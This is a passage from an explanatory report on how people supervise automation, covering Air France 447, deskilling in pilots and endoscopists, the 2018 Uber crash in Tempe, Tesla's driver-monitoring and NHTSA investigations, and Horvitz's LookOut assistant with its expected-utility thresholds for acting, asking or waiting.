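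BEA also studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and there was no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for it. All the aircraft stayed within safe limits, mostly because the pilots held a steady nose angle or deliberately descended. BEA included only cases with enough data to study, so they don't give a failure rate, but they do show that a crew could get through without diagnosing the fault as long as they did little to disturb the aircraft.

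### Which skills fade

If lack of practice makes takeovers worse, it matters which skills deteriorate first. The best-known test on airline pilots found their physical skills largely intact. Bainbridge had expected these skills to deteriorate, particularly the fine judgement of how far and when to move a control.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In the most demanding condition, flying by hand without the flight director, even pilots who said they seldom practised scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well. The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognising that an instrument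 had failed.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep such skills if they stay actively involved in supervising, which would be less demanding than hours of hand flying. But the correlation could also arise because pilots who find navigation easy have less trouble following what the automation is doing.

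The study was small, with sixteen pilots, and it can't show how much skill any of them had lost because nobody had tested them before they began relying on automation. It suggests that ordinary hand-flying practice would have addressed only part of the problem on flight 447. Pilots in the simulator were weak at recognising an instrument failure, which was the first thing the Air France crew had to do. The flying pilot's excessive stick movements fit the results less well, but the skills that survived in the simulator were ones the pilots had once learned thoroughly.

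Some evidence from real work comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, the doctor examines the lining of the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others.

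| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the fall to the doctors' exposure to AI. If they are right, a hospital could lose some of the benefit of AI whenever the software is unavailable.

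The evidence for that cause is weak, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work in a centre with or without AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, and busier doctors may find less. The last row of the table also shows that detection with AI was lower than detection without it had been a few months earlier. The software is supposed to raise detection, so something else may have changed at the centres.

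Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have still been able to spot adenomas but searched the screen less carefully after getting used to AI marking suspicious areas. Lost skill would require retraining, whereas prompt feedback and regular days without AI might correct a change of habit. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all without it, could measure the loss much better.

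### Training and the second pilot

In August 2009 the European aviation regulator ordered airlines to replace most probes of the type fitted to the lost aircraft. Training took longer to change. In 2013 the FAA gave US airlines until 2019 to add simulator practice in full stalls, recovery from upsets (when an aircraft unintentionally reaches an extreme angle or speed) and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. Since December 2019, new pilots in Europe have had to take a course on upsets in a real aeroplane before they train for their first two-pilot airliner.

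This is largely the remedy that Bainbridge recommended, and it covers the manoeuvres that the crew of flight 447 had not practised. It is harder to establish whether the remedy helps a surprised crew, because pilots expect a stall during a stall exercise, and real stalls are too rare in airline service for accident counts to provide an answer soon.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for long periods in cruise while the other sleeps, arguing that cockpit automation is already good enough to build on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of these extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCOs would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

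Waking the second pilot is part of the difficulty. Earlier research suggests that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the simulator, the procedure barred the woken pilot from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most crews found this hard to follow in an emergency, especially if that pilot was the captain. One experiment found no effect of recent sleep on crew performance, but it had few participants.

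A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated failure, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the error only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace this checking across all tasks, or detect a pilot's partial incapacity as well as a colleague can. They could not judge some proposed systems because the manufacturers had not supplied details.

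On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot saw the climb and told his colleague to descend. A lone pilot would have had to notice the climb himself. But the two pilots, and later a third, still failed to recognise the stall. A second person is a useful check only if the first can understand and act on what the second says.

EASA reached the same conclusion as its contractors, using today's cockpits as the reference. It needs more research and new technology before it can recommend the change, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, saying that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The study found only that the case for one pilot is unproven, and a better cockpit could change that.

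### The appeal trial

French courts have spent years considering whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reported that prosecutors had asked for the acquittals but then appealed so that the case could run its full course. Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error.

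On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the judges found the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training.

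The verdict is compatible with BEA's finding that the pilot's stick movements led to the stall, because the investigators were explaining the accident and had no mandate to assign blame, while the court had to decide who should have prevented it. The verdict gives operators some protection from blame for a takeover that their employer and the manufacturer had not prepared them for.

Newsday reported that both companies said they would appeal, so the ruling may not be final. Airbus (2026) announced that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. The company objected that the judgment contradicted both the prosecutors' submissions and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case.

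## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and drivers who supervise cars

A person who supervises an automated car may have four seconds to take over, whereas the crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes between losing the autopilot and hitting the sea. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

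### How the car failed to brake

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | What the software predicted or did |
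|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
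| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane. Each time the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

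Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the software held off hard braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a crash after the delay, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed. If not, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gently, because the engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

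Uber had some reason to fear false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. But braking hard at the start of the delay could have prevented this crash or made it much less severe. When the delay began, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Even if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to act, the car would have hit her at roughly 15 mph instead of 39. Uber's software could not have slowed the car this quickly even without the delay, because its settings limited how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

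The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake could have prevented the crash. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory brake on, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber removed both obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's commands would take priority.

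### What the operator was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On her first lap of the test route that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the sensors picked up Herzberg, and lasted five seconds. Vasquez started to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

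Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her personal phone for the whole trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

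Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. A lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a pedestrian or object if they used a phone.

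Uber's supervisors could have checked the inside camera's recordings for phone use, but they rarely did. In occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

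### How to divide the responsibility

The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing causes:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that probably impaired her judgment.
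- Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

The board called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is a broad term here, because deliberately breaking a rule by watching television at the wheel is different from checking a gauge too rarely. Still, Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and those uneventful laps may explain why breaking the rule felt safe.

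Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal outcome is nearly the reverse of the Paris appeal court's ruling on flight 447. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the *Arizona State Law Journal*, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position can reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

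In court, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that, with nobody else in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor is right that Vasquez knew the rule and could probably have prevented the death by following it, so she can be responsible for the lapse. But Uber bears most of the responsibility for making the lapse fatal, because it decided what would happen if an operator broke the rule, and it had already caught 18 operators breaking it. It made one person the main safeguard in an emergency and gave her an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact.

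Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be, Streetsblog USA reported. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a camera now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also removed the one-second delay and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

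### Why the job is harder than a pilot's

The most obvious difference between pilots and drivers who supervise automation is how much time they have to respond. A pilot at cruising altitude can usually spend some seconds working out what is wrong, but a car at 45 mph travels 20 metres every second and may have a pedestrian or another car just ahead.

Drivers also have far less preparation than airline pilots. Uber trained its operators for three weeks, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. That is short by airline standards, but it is much more training than owners of ordinary cars with automated steering get. An airline pilot also has a colleague, written procedures and regular simulator tests.

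The work was also monotonous. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Company rules let an operator drive for up to four and a half hours without a break, whereas Mackworth's subjects had already got worse after half an hour. Throughout, the operator was supposed to keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a car often gives no sign that it has failed. The crew of flight 447 heard an alarm when the autopilot disconnected. Uber's software recorded no fault as it drove towards Herzberg, because it predicted that the road would be clear. The operator therefore has to check the car's driving against the road continuously rather than wait for a warning.

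A driver's job is easier than a pilot's in one respect, because the right response is often just to brake, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Braking gives car designers a safe fallback of the kind Bainbridge recommended, although stopping suddenly in fast traffic has its own dangers.

### How quickly drivers take over

Engineers usually describe automated cars with a scale from the standards body SAE International, which is separate from Sheridan's ten levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car asks them to take over. At Level 4 the car needs no takeover in the conditions its makers designed it for.

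Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments on driving automation at Level 2 and above, with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. Averages in individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and even the shortest was more than three times as long as the warning Vasquez received.

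The table shows how takeover time changed when experimenters varied one condition. The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

| Comparison | Average change |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
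| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only | −1.41 s |

Age made no consistent difference, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious.

The 2.72-second average probably understates how long drivers take to react in a real emergency. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time, whereas a driver on the road may go months before the first emergency. Some experiments also left out people who did not react at all. However, almost all took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less urgency, which could have made the times longer. Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average, and Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times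 had more variation.

A fast takeover may not be a good one. The driver has to see what is happening, understand it, choose a response and get their hands and feet into position, but the experiments recorded only when the response began. Drivers with more time used it to check the mirrors and adjust their posture, while those with little time sometimes reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise manufacturers to give drivers more notice, for example with longer-range sensors, instead of trying to shorten the takeover.

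Trent Victor and colleagues showed on a test track in 2018 that watching the road with hands on the wheel does not always prevent a crash. They had 76 people supervise a car that steered itself very reliably until it reached an obstacle it would not avoid. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them drove into the obstacle while looking straight at it. Drivers had come to expect that the car would deal with it. Endsley and Kiris found the same gap between perceiving and understanding in the laboratory.

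### Ways to hold a driver's attention

Car makers mostly try to keep drivers attentive by detecting inattention and warning them. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven Level 2 systems on sale around 2017. Most of them inferred attention from the driver's handling of the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors' system used a camera pointed at the driver. Infiniti's system did not seem to react to inattention.

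Tesla's warnings had the most stages. The display first showed a message to hold the wheel, and two seconds later its edge began to pulse. The first beeps came after 15 seconds and more after 25. At 30 seconds the car locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip and began to slow down, and at 37 seconds it switched on the hazard lights. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 400 metres between the first message and the first beep. Such a sequence may wake a driver who has dozed off on an empty motorway, but it would not have helped Herzberg.

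A steering-wheel sensor detects a hand on the wheel, which is only a rough sign of attention. Some Tesla owners tricked the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered one company to stop selling a device for this purpose.

Drivers also adapt to attention warnings without any gadget. In a study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. They received 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, far fewer warnings escalated because drivers learned to respond to the first one, but they kept doing other things at the wheel. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that if drivers learn from the car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds,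 they will do that. Warnings therefore change only the behaviour that the sensor measures.

An eye-tracking camera measures something closer to attention and is harder to fool. It would have flagged Vasquez within seconds, on her first lap, but not the 21 drivers on the test track, who were looking at the obstacle. Lockouts penalize inattention, which gives drivers a reason to take the early warnings seriously. However, a driver who loses the automation because they are tired or distracted may carry on driving by hand in the same state.

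Experience with a system is a poor reason to relax these checks, because the drivers who know the system best have also had the most time to stop expecting it to fail. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed with a suggestion to stop reminding drivers to hold the wheel once they had driven more than 10,000 miles with the company's Full Self-Driving system. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reported that NHTSA then looked into the plan.

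### Tesla and the US regulator

Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires a driver to supervise it. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, NHTSA had set no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems and only invited developers to submit safety reports. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the reports and evaluate them, including how companies keep test operators attentive. Since then, NHTSA has regulated supervised driving mainly by collecting crash reports, investigating and pressing for recalls.

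In its longest investigation, into Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the US and sent out a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. More crashes followed, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update had worked.

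Full Self-Driving also handles junctions and traffic lights, where drivers have less time to take over after a mistake. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story reposted by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. As the car approaches a red light, the driver has to judge in the last second or two whether it is braking late or won't brake at all.

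On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 into Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The following month, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal crash, apparently this one, had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). If it was the same crash, the driver's intervention needs explaining as much as the software does, because a car that lets drivers take over at any moment also lets them take over by mistake.

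In October 2026, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. The agency put the number of vehicles affected at about 1,000 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

### The case for skipping supervised driving

If people supervise cars badly, manufacturers could stop asking them to. Cabrall and colleagues list this first among six possible solutions, although fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended it. Google chose it after letting employees try a car that drove itself on motorways. Cameras showed them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, the successor to Google's car project, said in 2017 that this behaviour was why the company had given up on handing control back to the driver. Waymo went on to build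 cars with nobody at the wheel, though people still help them remotely.

Tesla replies that supervised driving already saves lives. In December 2023 it argued that withholding such systems would be morally indefensible, and it regularly publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with its automation on than for US drivers in general. Manufacturers can also point out that driverless cars work only in certain places, while a supervised system can help drivers almost anywhere today.

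The argument is reasonable, but Tesla's figures do not establish it. Drivers have tended to use automation on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, and Teslas are newer than the average American car. A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same roads in equally modern cars, with and without automated steering.

Those modern cars would all have automatic emergency braking, which needs no supervisor. The person drives and the machine monitors, as Fitts's team suggested in 1951. The Volvo in Tempe worked this way until Uber's software switched off its automatic emergency braking.

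## LookOut: software that decides when to act, ask or wait

Automatic emergency braking acts without asking because a driver about to hit someone has no time to answer a question. An assistant on an office computer usually has time to ask, so it can act, ask first or leave the user alone. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how software could choose among these options, and built an email assistant called LookOut to try the idea. He presented the design in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), almost thirty years after research on mixed initiative began with a program that taught geography.

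### SCHOLAR and the levels of initiative

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to 1970, when Jaime Carbonell applied it to SCHOLAR, a program that taught students about South America. Other teaching programs of the time used text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had entered in advance. SCHOLAR generated its questions, corrections and replies from facts stored as a network of linked concepts, so students could ask their own questions at any point.

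In an example from Carbonell and Collins (1974), a student puts off answering a question and asks to hear about Peru. SCHOLAR lists a few facts about the country, then invites the student to answer the earlier question or ask another. It chose the facts using importance tags from 0 (most important) to 6. SCHOLAR added the tags together as the details became finer, so it would mention that Peru is in South America before it listed Peru's neighbours. This was an early way of deciding what was worth saying, but it did not consider whether the student had time to listen.

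James Allen of the University of Rochester later distinguished several levels of initiative. The first two examples below are based on the telephone pizza orders in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002).

| Level | What a participant may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited reporting | Give information out of turn | The program asks what size of pizza the caller wants, and the caller says "sausage" |
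| Subdialogue initiation | Start a short side exchange to clear something up | The program asks the caller to repeat the topping |
| Fixed subtask initiative | Take charge of certain parts of the job, settled beforehand | The program always runs the payment step |
| Negotiated initiative | Work out with the other who should lead | Two people with news to tell discuss who will go first |

Researchers still don't agree on a definition of mixed initiative. Jiang and Arkin propose a strict one, in which initiative is mixed only if each member of a team can take control from the other. Many robots described as mixed-initiative don't meet it, because only the operator can take over.

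### TRAINS and TRIPS

Allen's group at Rochester wanted a person and a computer to make plans together by talking. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) described a program that helped a user route trains between North American cities. The user could speak, type or click on a map. More than 100 people tried the program.

In one session, the user asked to send trains from Chicago to Detroit. The program drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would add five hours, and the user accepted the delay. When the user wanted to go from Atlanta to Syracuse, the program asked for a route. It then reported construction delays at Cincinnati, and the user chose another route. The user never explained why one delay was acceptable and the other wasn't. Ferguson and colleagues argue that real planners often have preferences they can't state in advance.

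The program needed help partly because its designers had weakened it. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops between cities, and it chose among possible paths at random. TRAINS-95 is therefore poor evidence that people and software plan better together than apart. Ferguson and colleagues had a better argument, based on an hour of recordings of two people solving similar problems. Only 23% of what the pair said suggested a course of action, while 25% compared options and 13% established the current situation. Even a perfect route finder would therefore have left them with most of the conversation still to have.

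TRAINS-95 produced a rough plan as soon as it could and let the user correct it, which avoids many questions when a wrong draft is easy to fix. Its successor, TRIPS, had the harder job of helping a user evacuate an imaginary island before a hurricane. In *The Pacifica Domain*, Ferguson and Allen (1998) could make the problem difficult enough that TRIPS could not solve it alone. The program also had to guess what users meant. If a truck was due to evacuate a town and the user asked whether a helicopter could do it, the user might want to change the plan or might only want to know whether it was possible.

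### Shneiderman against Maes

Other researchers doubted that software should take the initiative at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favoured direct manipulation, in which users point at things on the screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse their actions. Pattie Maes of MIT favoured software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on them unprompted. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from their debates at two conferences.

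Maes argued that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. One of her group's agents sold second-hand CDs. The owner could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for two months, then leave it to haggle. Maes compared this to hiring a car mechanic, where the car's owner gives up control of the details and saves a lot of time.

Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what software would do, so that they could take responsibility for the result. He gave the example of his own autofocus camera, which a colleague borrowed to photograph one of the debates. The colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were useless.

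Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that an agent still needs a good direct-manipulation interface, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive software behind the interface as long as the controls stayed predictable. They also had different tasks in mind. Maes worked on ones such as suggesting web pages, where a mistake does little harm. When someone asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman pointed to Sheridan's work and warned that operators who can't predict an automatic system are likely to switch it off in an emergency.

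Two years later, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and Guinn, offered a way past the dispute. Marti Hearst's introduction adds timing to the argument that people and computers have different strengths, so that each contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Horvitz's main contribution was a method for judging when that time is.

### How LookOut worked

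LookOut ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. It asked first if the probability was in a middle range, and did nothing if the probability was low.

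The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A separate part of the program worked out dates from phrases such as "tomorrow" or "grab lunch", counting from the day the sender wrote the message. When the program couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the most likely day, week or month and left the user to finish the scheduling.

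Users could set LookOut to act only when they clicked its icon, or let it open windows and ask questions on its own. They could also have an animated character speak the questions and listen for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It stayed longer if the user said "hmm".

Horvitz set out twelve principles for software of this kind. In the university course slides *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu groups them under four questions for a designer.

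| Question | Horvitz's principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Automate only what gives real value over doing the job by hand; weigh the expected costs and benefits of acting |
| Does the software know enough? | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals; ask when the answer would settle an important doubt; attempt less when less certain |
| Is this a good time? | Consider what the user is attending to; make wrong guesses cheap; behave politely |
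| Can the user stay in control? | Let users start and stop the service directly; let them refine its results; remember recent exchanges; keep learning from the user |

Several of these principles meet Shneiderman's demands for control. The most useful of them is probably that software should attempt less when it is uncertain. If LookOut misunderstands the day, opening the calendar at the right week still saves the user some work, but creating an appointment on the wrong day could make someone miss a meeting.

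### The threshold for acting

Weighing costs and benefits is the principle that Horvitz made mathematical. Let G mean that the user has the goal, here scheduling a meeting, and let A mean that the software acts. There are four possible outcomes, since the software may act or not and the user may have the goal or not. Each gets a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

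acting: *p* · u(A, G) + (1 − *p*) · u(A, not G)

not acting: *p* · u(not A, G) + (1 − *p*) · u(not A, not G)

The software should act when the first is larger. The two are equal when

*p* · [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)] = (1 − *p*) · [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)].

The bracket on the left is the benefit of help that the user wants. The bracket on the right is the harm done by help that the user doesn't want. Solving for *p* gives the threshold, which Horvitz calls p*:

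p* = [u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] / ([u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(not A, G)])

The threshold p* is the harm of unwanted help divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help. Suppose wanted help is worth 1 and unwanted help is worth 0, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 0.9 if not. The harm is then 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and the benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. LookOut should open the calendar only if it estimates a probability above 60% that the user wants it.

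By Horvitz's formula, software should act even when the need for action is unlikely, if failing to act would do far more harm than acting needlessly. Mutlu's slides give the example of the Apple Watch, which can call the emergency services after detecting a fall. Its threshold for calling should be low by the formula, because failing to call can be fatal, though the slides describe it as high. If a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful as a needless call, the threshold p* is only 0.01.

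### Adding the option to ask

Asking usually does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, and is a little less useful when the user does. Suppose a question is worth 0.85 if the user has the goal and 0.6 if not. The same calculation, applied to each neighbouring pair of options, gives two thresholds:

between silence and asking: (0.9 − 0.6) / [(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.85 − 0.4)] = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4

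between asking and acting: (0.6 − 0) / [(0.6 − 0) + (1 − 0.85)] = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8

The software should stay silent below 40%, ask between 40% and 80%, and act above 80%. The old threshold of 60% no longer matters, because asking is better there than staying silent or acting. If questions were much more annoying, the software would never ask and would simply start acting at 60%.

How being busy changes the utilities depends on why the user is busy. Someone concentrating on other work is bothered more by an unwanted window or question, so both thresholds should rise. Someone in a hurry to schedule a meeting loses more if the software does nothing, and also loses time answering a question, so both should fall. The table gives an example of each. The utility of unwanted help can be below 0 because only the differences between utilities affect the thresholds.

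| User | Changed utilities | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 40% | 80% |
| Concentrating on other work | Unwanted help −0.6; unwanted question 0.3 | 57% | 86% |
| In a hurry to schedule | Silence when help is wanted 0.1; wanted question 0.7 | 33% | 67% |

If an email had a 50% chance of being about a meeting, the program would therefore ask the ordinary user and the hurried user a question, but not the user who is concentrating. A program that detects only rapid typing can't distinguish the hurried user from the one who is concentrating.

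The software also needs a rule for when the user doesn't reply. LookOut treated silence as a refusal, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the machine needs approval. After a fall, the Apple Watch asks whether the wearer is all right and calls for help if there is no response within 60 seconds, which is level 6. Both rules are sensible, because an email user who doesn't answer is probably busy, while a wearer who doesn't answer may be unconscious.

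### Where the numbers come from

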